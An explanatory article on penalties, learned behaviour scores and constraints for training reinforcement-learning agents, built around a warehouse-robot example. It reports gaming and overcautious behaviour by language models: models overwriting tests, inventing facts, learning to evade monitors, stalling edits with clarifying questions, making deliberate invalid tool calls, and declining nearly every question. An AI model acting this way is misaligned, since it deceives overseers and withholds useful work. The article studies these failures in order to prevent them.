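# Learned behaviour scores and hand-written penalties for constraining reinforcement-learning agents

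## What does it mean to penalise or constrain a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, using a numerical signal called reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to make large language models (the systems behind chatbots) better at mathematics and coding. A designer sets the reward so that good performance should produce a high total. Training then favours whatever behaviour produces high totals, which may include dangerous, destructive or otherwise unintended behaviour. To discourage or prevent such behaviour, designers need a way to detect it and a way to respond to it.

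An agent is a program that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-cleaning robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot receives positive rewards for actions that bring the mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for failures such as breaking the mug.

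The full record of one run, with the situations the agent met and the actions it took, is a trajectory. The total reward collected over a trajectory is the return. (Many algorithms count later rewards for slightly less than earlier ones, a refinement that does not matter here.) Chance usually plays some part in both the environment and the policy, so the same policy can produce a good run one day and a poor one the next. Training therefore aims at the average. In the notation that Murphy (2024) uses in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-length overview, the goal is the policy π that maximises

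E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)],

where s is the situation at each step, a is the action, R is the reward function, and E stands for the average over all the trajectories that π might produce.

A warehouse robot carries parcels from the shelves to a packing bench. It can take a shortcut across a walkway that people use, which earns a reward of 10 per delivery, or a long route that avoids the walkway but takes more time, which earns 8. The designers chose these rewards to encourage speed and did not think about the walkway. If each delivery counts as one trajectory, the return is either 10 or 8, and an untrained robot that picks each route half the time averages 9. A typical training algorithm compares each return with the average and makes the actions that led to above-average returns more likely. The shortcut's return is 1 above the average and the long route's is 1 below, so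 the algorithm shifts the policy a little towards the shortcut after each batch of deliveries, until the robot takes it nearly every time.

This calculation does not include pedestrians. The robot may well have a camera that detects them, but detecting them affects the policy only where it helps to raise the return. So the robot accounts for a person who blocks its way and slows the delivery, but not for one who has to jump aside. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same point with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A designer who anticipates this can add a negative reward for breaking the vase, but a room contains many other things, and a reward that covers one aspect of an environment may amount to indifference about the rest.

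### Measuring the behaviour

To keep the robot off the walkway, the designers must decide where their measure of bad behaviour comes from (its source) and what to do with the measurement (its enforcement). Discussions of the subject often treat these two decisions as one.

One possible source is a rule written in code. The designers draw the walkway on a map of the warehouse, and at every step the code outputs 1 if the robot's position is inside the drawn area and 0 if it is not. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) uses rules of this form for a simulated agent that has to reach a goal, including one that detects whether the agent is standing in lava. Such a rule is easy to inspect, and anyone can work out in advance how it will classify a given position. It is also crude. It gives the same output for an empty walkway at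 night as for a crowded one at noon, and if the warehouse manager moves the walkway without updating the map, the code still checks the old location.

The other source is a function trained on data. The designers collect video clips of the robot working and ask warehouse staff either to mark each clip as acceptable or unacceptable, or to say which of two clips is worse. They then train a function to predict these judgements. For each new trajectory, the function outputs a number called the behaviour score, which in this example is higher the more likely staff are to object. Crossing just in front of a pedestrian might score 0.9, and crossing an empty walkway 0.2. The score might also be high when the robot brushes past someone in a storage aisle, even though no one wrote a rule about aisles.

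That ability to pick up unwritten standards is the main reason to learn a measure. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, give the examples of robot navigation and self-driving cars, where an uncomfortable manoeuvre is hard to quantify and partly a matter of taste. The drawback is that the function is learned only from the clips. If every unacceptable clip shows the day shift, the function may treat daylight as part of what makes a crossing bad, and give night-time crossings a low score whether or not anyone is on the walkway. Nobody can spot this error by looking at the function, the way they could spot an error on a map.

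### Acting on the measurement

The simplest form of enforcement is a fixed penalty. The designers choose a weight w and change the reward to

new reward = old reward − w × (1 if the robot crossed the walkway, 0 if not).

With w set at 3, a delivery by the shortcut is worth 7 and one by the long route is still worth 8, so training now steers the robot away from the walkway instead of towards it.

With a limit, the designers instead leave the rewards at 10 and 8 and record crossings as a separate number, the cost. The training algorithm then searches for the highest average return among policies whose average cost stays within a budget, a requirement called a constraint. If the budget is one crossing per 20 deliveries, the best policy uses the shortcut for 5% of deliveries and averages 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 8 = 8.1 per delivery. Many algorithms find this policy by adjusting a penalty weight, called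 a multiplier, during training.

Designers can also drop offending trajectories from training. The robot still makes the crossing and collects its 10, but the algorithm that updates the policy never receives that delivery's record. This removes the encouragement to cross without directly discouraging it. If only long-route deliveries remain, and all of them earned 8, the algorithm has no difference in return to act on.

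Finally, designers can block actions with a filter, often called a shield, that replaces a forbidden command from the policy before the robot carries it out. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) groups shields with other methods that restrict the available actions without changing the learning procedure.

Each form of enforcement can work with either source:

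| Enforcement | Written rule (map of the walkway) | Learned score (trained on judged clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Subtract 3 for each delivery that enters the mapped area | Subtract an amount in proportion to the score |
| Limit on average cost | Keep entries to one delivery in 20 on average | Keep the average score at or below a budget |
| Dropping trajectories | Leave out deliveries that entered the mapped area | Leave out deliveries that scored above a threshold |
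| Blocking | Replace any command that would take the robot into the mapped area | Replace any command whose predicted result scores above a threshold |

These combinations appear in published work. Roy and colleagues apply the same kind of written rule first through fixed penalty weights and then as a limit on how often the event may occur. Li and colleagues learn a cost from human comparisons and safe/unsafe labels, and limit its average. In the blocking row, *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* lists both shields that use an explicit safety specification and filters that use a learned cost model or a risk estimate.

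Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give the clearest example of one source used with several kinds of enforcement, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. To catch this, they used two monitors, which are behaviour scores applied during training to flag misconduct. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity, and the other was a larger language model acting as judge. They compared three uses of the same monitor: a penalty proportional to its score, a flat penalty whenever the score passed a threshold, and removing flagged answers from training. The choice affected how often the model kept cheating and whether it learned to evade the monitor.

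A bad result for a learned score under a heavy penalty is weak evidence against learned scores in general, because the penalty may have caused it. Comparing written and learned measures is informative only if both are enforced in the same way, and much of the literature changes the measure and the enforcement at once.

### Two ways for the measure to fail

Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. Training reinforces this behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution, because both earn the same reward (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026).

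Dharna and colleagues retell two well-known cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained on the game's own score learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. In the other case, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. These cases show that agents can exploit flaws in both written scores and human judgement.

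Definitions of reward hacking differ in borderline cases. Murphy also counts cases in which the user forgot to state a constraint, so on that view the warehouse robot's shortcut is already a hack. On the narrower definition it is not, because the parcel does arrive and the crossing is a side effect that the reward left out. A robot that trips the sensor at the packing bench without unloading anything would be hacking its reward on either definition. Once the designers have added a penalty for crossings, staying off the walkway is part of the task, so a robot that finds a strip of walkway missing from the map and crosses there for the full 10 would also be hacking its reward on both definitions.

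Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a function was trained on and the data it is later applied to. Training the agent can cause this mismatch for a behaviour score, because training changes what the agent does. The staff judged clips of the robot as it behaved at the time, and a few weeks of training may produce manoeuvres that appear in none of those clips. The score still returns a number for these manoeuvres, but nothing in the judged clips shows that the number is right.

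Wong and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in a second task, in which the language model wrote short biographies and could raise its reward by inventing facts. Their probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data, but only about 30% of the facts the model invented as it learned to exploit the reward. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, since the probe's training data came from outside the biography task. Either way, the 68% figure was a poor guide to how well the probe would detect the model's inventions.

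Distribution shift can occur without reward hacking, for instance when the robot moves to a new wing of the warehouse and meets situations that no one has judged. The two often occur together, though, because the agent may be able to collect reward it should not get in situations where the score is wrong. A written rule has no training data to differ from, but it can still be applied in situations that its writers did not foresee, such as the relocated walkway.

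### How much assurance a designer needs

Sometimes a designer only wants less of a behaviour. If the walkway is nearly always empty and crossings merely annoy the staff, fewer crossings are an improvement and the designer does not need to set a numerical limit. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), describes this as the weakest of three levels of safety, at which the system encourages compliance, for example through a penalty, but does not guarantee it.

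In other settings the designer wants to limit how often an event occurs, for example to one crossing in 20 deliveries. A limit on average cost can express this directly. Roy and colleagues note that when the cost is 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the rate of the event, so the designer can state the budget as a percentage. However, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a constraint on expected cost does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within the budget. Suppose a trajectory now covers a shift of 100 deliveries, and the budget is an average of five crossings per shift. A robot that crosses on all 100 deliveries in one shift out of 20, and never in the other 19, meets that budget exactly.

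This is presumably why Brunke and colleagues put limits on average cost at the same level as penalties, and reserve their middle level for constraints that hold with a stated probability. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies one such constraint, a limit on the probability that a trajectory's total cost exceeds a threshold. A requirement that no more than 1% of shifts contain over five crossings would rule out the robot just described, which exceeds five crossings in 5% of shifts. Such constraints make the problem harder, because small errors in the model of the environment can determine whether a policy meets the requirement.

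Sometimes the designer wants the behaviour never to happen. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of robots that work around people and should never injure anyone while exploring (trying out actions in order to learn). A penalty alone cannot ensure this, because it takes effect only after the behaviour has occurred, and an untrained robot learns to avoid the penalty by incurring it a number of times.

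Brunke and colleagues define the strongest level as a constraint that holds at every step, and they stress that any such guarantee depends on the assumptions built into the problem. A filter that works from the map can keep the robot out of the mapped area if its position estimate is accurate and it can stop in time. This keeps the robot off the walkway only if the mapped area covers it. A filter that works from the learned score can block only the commands that score as dangerous, so it may let some dangerous commands through.

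## Why are hand-written penalties hard to set, and when do they work?

In the warehouse example, a penalty of 3 per crossing made the long route worth more than the shortcut. That result assumed that a robot on the long route never enters the walkway. Early in training the robot steers badly, so suppose it strays onto the walkway by accident on a fraction q of its long-route trips. The rule that checks its position against the map gives the same output for an accident as for a deliberate crossing, so the penalty, now written P, applies to both. The robot can also stay parked, which earns 0. The average returns are then:

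- shortcut: 10 − P
- long route: 8 − qP
- parking: 0

The long route beats the shortcut if 8 − qP > 10 − P, which means P > 2/(1 − q). It beats parking if 8 − qP > 0, which means P < 8/q.

| Share of long-route trips that stray (q) | P must be above | P must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no upper limit |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 |

At q = 0.5, the old penalty of 3 is too small because it leaves the shortcut worth 7 and the long route worth 6.5, so training steers the robot onto the walkway just as it would with no penalty. A penalty of 20 is too large because it makes the shortcut worth −10 and the long route −2, so the robot does best to park. At q = 0.8, no penalty makes the long route strictly better than both alternatives. The shortcut is best for any penalty below 10, and parking is best for any penalty above it.

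A robot that has learned to park gets no more practice on the long route, so q stays the same. With practice it might have reached q = 0.1. A penalty of 20 would then have been fine, because the long route would have been worth 6. The right penalty depends on the robot's skill, which changes during training and which the designers do not know in advance. Under suitable assumptions, they can calculate a penalty so large that the best policy is provably safe, but that policy may be to park.

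### Penalties for self-driving cars

Published rewards for self-driving cars show how low designers have set penalties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They studied ten closely, all from 2017 to 2020, and could estimate returns for nine of those.

Knox and colleagues first compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The crash had the higher return under seven of the nine reward functions. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gave 1 for every metre of progress and deducted at most 0.00002 for collision damage. They estimated that, under this reward, a 1 km trip ending in a crash at the halfway point would score 501, while the parked car would score 0.

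Parking did beat crashing under the other two reward functions. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk of a crash it would take to make driving worse than parking. They estimated the return of a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They then looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and parking have the same average return:

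return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash).

In their illustration, parking returns −5, success 10 and a crash −10, so driving and parking have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p = 0.25. Driving is therefore better even for a car that crashes on almost three trips out of four. To compare this with human drivers, they converted p into distance. At p = 0.25, the car completes an average of a third of a trip for every crash, plus half a trip before crashing. If a trip is 1 km long, the car drives 0.83 km per collision.

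One of the two reward functions came from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. The car gained 1 for getting across, lost 10 for a collision and lost 0.01 at every time step, so waiting until time ran out lost it 1 in total. Even with a collision penalty ten times the reward for success, driving scored the same as waiting at about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision.

The strictest of the nine reward functions scored driving and parking equally at about 1 km per collision. Under that reward, driving still scores higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the US. The comparison is rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, and they estimated the drunk drivers' crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game,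 where crashes matter less. But only a very large error would close a 2,000-fold gap.

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. But for the intersection reward to break even at the crash rate of those drunk teenagers, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to roughly 180,000, with the reward for success still at 1. With a penalty that large, a car that has barely learned to steer would do best never to move.

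Knox and colleagues consider this objection and reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its full value as the driving improves. The full penalty then expresses how much risk the designers accept, while the smaller penalties temporarily help the agent learn. Knox and colleagues did not test either approach.

A designer might need to raise the penalty during training, as the warehouse example shows. Suppose that a practised robot strays on only 5% of long-route trips, and could avoid straying altogether by driving more slowly, for a reward of 7 instead of 8. Once the penalty is counted, slowing down is better only if P is above 20. But with a penalty of 20 at the start, when q was 0.5, the robot would have learned to park, so no single value of P works at both stages.

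Designers also have to choose which events to penalise. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included terms to encourage behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as a penalty for changing lanes. That penalty also applies when the car changes lanes to keep clear of an unpredictable pedestrian.

### Finding a penalty by trial and error

*Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with penalties that were too small and penalties that were too large. The researchers worked with Aurora, an agent that decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared internet link. They wanted to stop it from taking more and more of the link at other senders' expense. They wrote a rule that flagged any third consecutive increase in the sending rate, and replaced the reward for a flagged step with a fixed penalty.

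Penalties below 2 failed to enforce the rule, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted the agent's main task. Yerushalmi and colleagues settled on 4.5. Violations fell from 9–11% of steps to about 0.34%, and the agent still reached a similar level of reward, but it needed about 40,000 rounds of training to reach it, compared with about 3,000 without the rule.

The experiments counted violations of the rule but did not measure how much of the link was left for other senders. An agent that raises its rate twice, holds it for one step and then repeats the pattern would obey the rule but could still crowd out the other senders.

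Developers of language-model agents still have to set penalties within a narrow range. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a small penalty when an action leads to an observation it has already seen. A penalty of one tenth of the reward for success destabilised training, one hundredth made no difference, and one fortieth gave a consistent improvement. *HIPIF* (2026) compares three penalties for repeating an action, using an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulator. A penalty of 0.05 was slightly too weak, 0.2 helped at first but made later training erratic, and 0.1 was the best compromise.

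The same penalty can also have different effects on different models. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training language models to write formal descriptions of business processes with and without a penalty of 1 for invalid output. The penalty had no significant effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which already produced very little invalid output. For Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the penalty lowered the score for correct syntax from 0.888 to 0.750.

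Developers still use hand-written penalties to train new models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a language model trained with penalties for formatting violations and faulty calls to external tools. The training method also offsets each extra penalty elsewhere in the batch, because too much negative pressure can make the model's output increasingly random.

Most designers set penalties by trial and error. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues trained an agent, looked at how it behaved, adjusted the reward and trained again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. Training an agent for every weight on a grid, as Roy and colleagues did, is more systematic but takes many training runs.

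Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for a small task. An agent moves around a grid that has food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

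In 53% of cases, the best policy under the chosen rewards was not the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty. With these rewards, the agent's best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. The participant had ranked the four conditions by how good each seemed, as 83% of the group did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over a run.

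Designers can make the same mistake with penalties. Suppose the warehouse designers subtract 0.8 for every time step the robot spends on the walkway, and crossing takes four steps at normal speed. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, less than the 8 for the long route. But a robot that crosses at double speed spends only two steps there and gets 10 − 1.6 = 8.4, so a penalty meant to protect pedestrians gives the robot an incentive to speed past them.

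Tuning can also fit a reward too closely to one training algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that encoded the task in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 68% had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. So a penalty that works well may need retuning when the team changes its training algorithm.

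### When training settles on doing nothing

The penalty window shows which policy is best, but training may not find it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in language models that can either answer a question or decline. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and declining, like parking, earns 0. If the model's answer has probability c of being correct, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 82%.

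Che and colleagues proved that under certain conditions training drifts towards a model that declines nearly everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average, which is often why the penalty was added. Training then lowers the model's general tendency to answer. Because the model uses shared internal signals to decide whether to answer, it also stops answering questions it would get right. Once answers are rare, training has very few to learn from, so it corrects the problem extremely slowly. In one experiment, it took at most ten training updates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to stop answering questions it could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

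At this stage the size of the penalty may not matter. A common training method samples a group of responses to each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward, then dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If seven of eight responses decline and one gives a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets a scaled score of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. In effect λ becomes 1, and the threshold for answering drops from 82% to 50%.

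To fix this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, and they reward both accuracy and honest confidence. A filter withholds low-confidence answers only after training. In their experiments, this raised both the share of questions answered and the accuracy of the answers.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar problem in a commercial product, the coding tool Cursor. The company behind Cursor trained its model on the reactions of real users, and part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not lower its reward. Editing rates fell steeply, and the engineers changed the reward when they noticed.

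Jackson and colleagues also report that when engineers left responses with invalid tool calls out of training, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because an excluded response could not earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by keeping those responses in the data and counting them as failures.

### Penalising actions while rewarding results

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for hand-written penalties. Li works at Pine AI, which builds agents that make phone calls and deal with customer service for users, and so has a commercial interest in training such agents. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction.

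Li and Shi argue that code can detect bad moves much more reliably than it detects progress. A few lines of code can check whether an agent phoned someone outside business hours, but it is far harder to write code that determines whether the call brought a billing dispute closer to a settlement. They therefore keep the reward for completing the task and add hand-written penalties for particular actions along the way.

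A program called a rule engine checks each action against the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, for instance by overwriting a file the agent has not read, the penalty applies only to the text of that action. In the warehouse example, the penalty instead lowers the return for the whole delivery, and training has to work out which action caused the penalty. The engine also gives a small credit when the agent meets a requirement, such as reading the file first. Training scales these penalties and credits separately from the task reward so that neither makes the other negligible.

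Hand-written penalties can give an agent something to learn from even when every attempt at a task fails. Li and Shi's training compares several attempts at the same task, as does the method that Che and colleagues analysed. If an agent tries four times to fix a bug and fails each time, all four attempts earn 0, none is better than the average, and training changes nothing. But if two of those attempts also ran a destructive command and lost 1 for it, the average is −0.5. The two clean attempts are above that average, so training makes the destructive command less likely. The same applies when all four attempts succeed.

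A reward for partial progress would help here only if some attempts got further than others. Li and Shi checked this on software repairs where an agent could pass some of the hidden tests without passing all. In 156 attempts, a 30-billion-parameter model passed none of the tests, so a reward for progress would have been 0 every time.

They then trained a smaller model on bug fixes that it almost never solved. With only the reward for success, its behaviour stayed the same throughout training. With penalties and credits, it ran many more tests and made fewer untested edits, but still fixed essentially no bugs. Part of this change was bound to happen because the credits rewarded running tests. The drop in penalised behaviour is better evidence, but it comes from only two training runs.

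When every attempt fails, the penalty may be the only signal left, and the agent can avoid it most easily by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for invalid proof steps and no reward for finished proofs, and its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. When they added a credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed.

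They propose four design rules to avoid the trap:

1. Penalise a specific action that code can check, and never a mere lack of progress, because an agent that takes no steps takes no unproductive ones.
2. Keep the reward for completing the task as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
4. Make sure that the agent can discover the compliant behaviour during training, and that neither the penalty nor the credit is easy to game.

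*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* penalises repeated observations, which comes close to breaking the first rule. The penalty still helped, presumably because it was small and the agent was still rewarded for success.

Li and Shi illustrate the fourth rule with a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Every method based on reward alone failed because the agent never tried this during training, so it never received the credit for doing it. A single demonstration was enough to solve the problem.

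On simple simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, agents trained only for success broke the rules in nearly every episode. The full method brought violations close to zero and kept success high. A more realistic test used TerminalBench, where an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Across five training runs with the small model Qwen3-4B, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode.

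Success on TerminalBench was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with about four before, so it had not fallen into the inaction trap. But it completed only about one task in ten, which left its success rate little room to fall. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent less successful, a limitation Li and Shi acknowledge.

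In an appendix, Li and Shi replaced the written rule with a learned judge and kept the penalty the same. The judge was the same small language model as the agent, and it caught every violation, though about 6% of its flags were false alarms. Agents averaged 0.38 violations per episode when trained with the rule and 0.94 when trained with the judge. The judge did no better when Li and Shi froze it during training, so they blame the false alarms.

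This is only limited evidence against learned judges. The rule-trained agents averaged 33% task success and the judge-trained agents 0%, but the spread of the results suggests that only one of the three runs with the rule succeeded. The judge still caught every violation, so the agent wasn't fooling it, though Li and Shi's warning that a learned judge gives the agent something new to game may be true in general. The agent failed to learn, and a larger judge, or one trained specifically for the task, might have done better.

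### What a written rule cannot cover

Li and Shi chose all their penalties by hand, from what they knew about each task. A hand-written penalty can cover only behaviour that someone thought to list. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to accelerate and brake hard because its reward leaves out the passengers' experience. Designers can add a penalty once they notice the problem, but by then the agent has learned the behaviour.

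Some behaviour is easy to describe but hard to detect with code. For example, a self-driving car may frighten passengers by braking later than they would, even when it is in no danger of hitting anything. Knox and colleagues considered measuring this by surveying passengers or checking whether they use the service again. Surveys can be biased and would be a nuisance after every trip, and neither method gives designers a simple event to penalise.

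Li and Shi had the same difficulty when they trained an agent to handle airline customer service. General rules, such as requiring confirmation before certain actions, made matters worse because the agent learned to avoid those actions altogether. Rules taken from the airline's own policies, such as a ban on changing basic-economy bookings, prevented this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained only on the outcome. Even when code confirms that the airline allows a change, it cannot check whether that is the change the customer wanted.

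A learned judge spotted these failures better than the written rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. But when Li and Shi trained the agent on the judge's verdicts, its average reward fell from 0.01 to zero, while an agent trained only on the outcome improved from 0.09 to 0.50.

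## What changes when a penalty becomes a limit on average behaviour?

With a limit on average cost, the designer sets a budget and the training algorithm finds the penalty weight. The standard formal version of this is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of an environment in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current situation and the agent's action. The constrained version adds a cost C and a budget d. The goal is the policy π that

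maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the average return and J_C is the average total cost per trajectory. A task can have several costs, each with its own budget.

Suppose the warehouse robot now never strays onto the walkway by accident. Each crossing has a cost of 1, and the designers allow crossings on 10% of deliveries, so d = 0.1. The best policy takes the shortcut on a random 10% of deliveries and earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 on average.

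No fixed penalty makes crossing 10% of the time the single best policy. The robot earns the most by always crossing if the penalty is below 2, and by never crossing if it is above 2. At exactly 2, both routes are worth 8, so every mixture of them earns the same.

### How training adjusts the weight

Many algorithms combine the return and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

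Here λ is the multiplier. For any given λ, the policy with the highest L is the one that earns the most reward after subtracting λ times the cost, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can look for it. The algorithm then measures the average cost and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. The price rises while the cost is over budget and falls while it is under.

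Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and in each round the robot fully learns the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Value of shortcut (long route: 8) | Route taken | Cost minus budget | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | shortcut | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.1 | shortcut | +0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 8.2 | shortcut | +0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 7.3 | long | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 5–10 | 2.6 to 2.1 | 7.4 to 7.9 | long | −0.1 | 2.5 to 2.0 |
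| 11 | 2.0 | 8 (a tie) | long | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 8.1 | shortcut | +0.9 | 2.8 |

From here on, the multiplier cycles. One round of crossing raises it by 0.9, and nine rounds without crossing lower it by 0.1 each. Over a full cycle, the robot crosses on 10% of deliveries and averages 8.2, which matches the best possible policy.

However, no single round uses that policy. If the designers install the policy from round 12, the robot will cross on every delivery, which is ten times the budget. If they install the policy from any of the next nine rounds, it will never cross and will earn only 8. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 2 but does not stop the switching.

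### Why the right multiplier may not give the right policy

For any multiplier, the highest value of L is at least as large as the best return within the budget, because a policy that meets the budget loses nothing from the λ term. For the robot, this highest value is 10 when λ = 0, 9.1 when λ = 1, 8.2 when λ = 2 and 8.3 when λ = 3. The lowest of these values, 8.2, equals the best return within the budget, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero.

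Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. The proof relies on the fact that, given any two policies and any weighting between them, some policy achieves the weighted average of their returns and costs.

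The result holds approximately for neural networks, with a gap that shrinks as the network can represent more policies. Paternain and colleagues caution that commonly used networks are more limited than this assumes. The result can also fail when the designers are unsure how the environment behaves and want the limit to hold regardless. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives such an example, where the gap is not zero.

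Paternain and colleagues tried the multiplier method on a small grid with two bridges, one safe and one unsafe. The shortest path to the goal crossed the unsafe bridge. They required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability, and it learned to take the longer route over the safe one.

A zero gap means that some multiplier gives the right value for the best return, but training with that multiplier may not find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, shows this with an agent that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The best policy is to choose between the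 two available moves by tossing a coin, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

Suppose rewards replace the two requirements, so that each step at the base earns 1 and each step at a site earns that site's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the sites. If either weight is above 1, the agent earns the most by staying permanently at the site with the larger weight. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same.

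An ordinary reinforcement-learning problem always has a best policy that involves no randomness, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. At the right multiplier, the policy that solves the constrained problem can therefore earn the same penalised reward as policies that break the limit, as it does for the warehouse robot when λ = 2.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. The policy takes the current multiplier as an extra input and learns during training how to act at each value. If the warehouse robot updated its multiplier after every delivery, it would cross once, take the long route nine times and then cross again.

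This procedure provably meets the limits in the long run with probability one, under standard assumptions, and achieves a return close to the best possible. In a simulation with four areas that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 test runs met the requirements. However, the agent must keep measuring its cost while it works, which may be difficult if the measurement depends on a simulator or human judges.

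### Reducing the oscillation

In real training, the policy changes gradually, so it lags behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran an ordinary multiplier method on the two-site example, the policy switched about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier had passed the switching point. The multiplier kept rising during that delay, which made the swings larger.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel addressed this with PID control, a method from control engineering (*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, 2020). The ordinary update responds only to the overrun that has built up. Their version also responds to the current overrun and to how fast the cost is rising, so the multiplier can react sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances to the calculation and reports less oscillation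 in simulated tasks.

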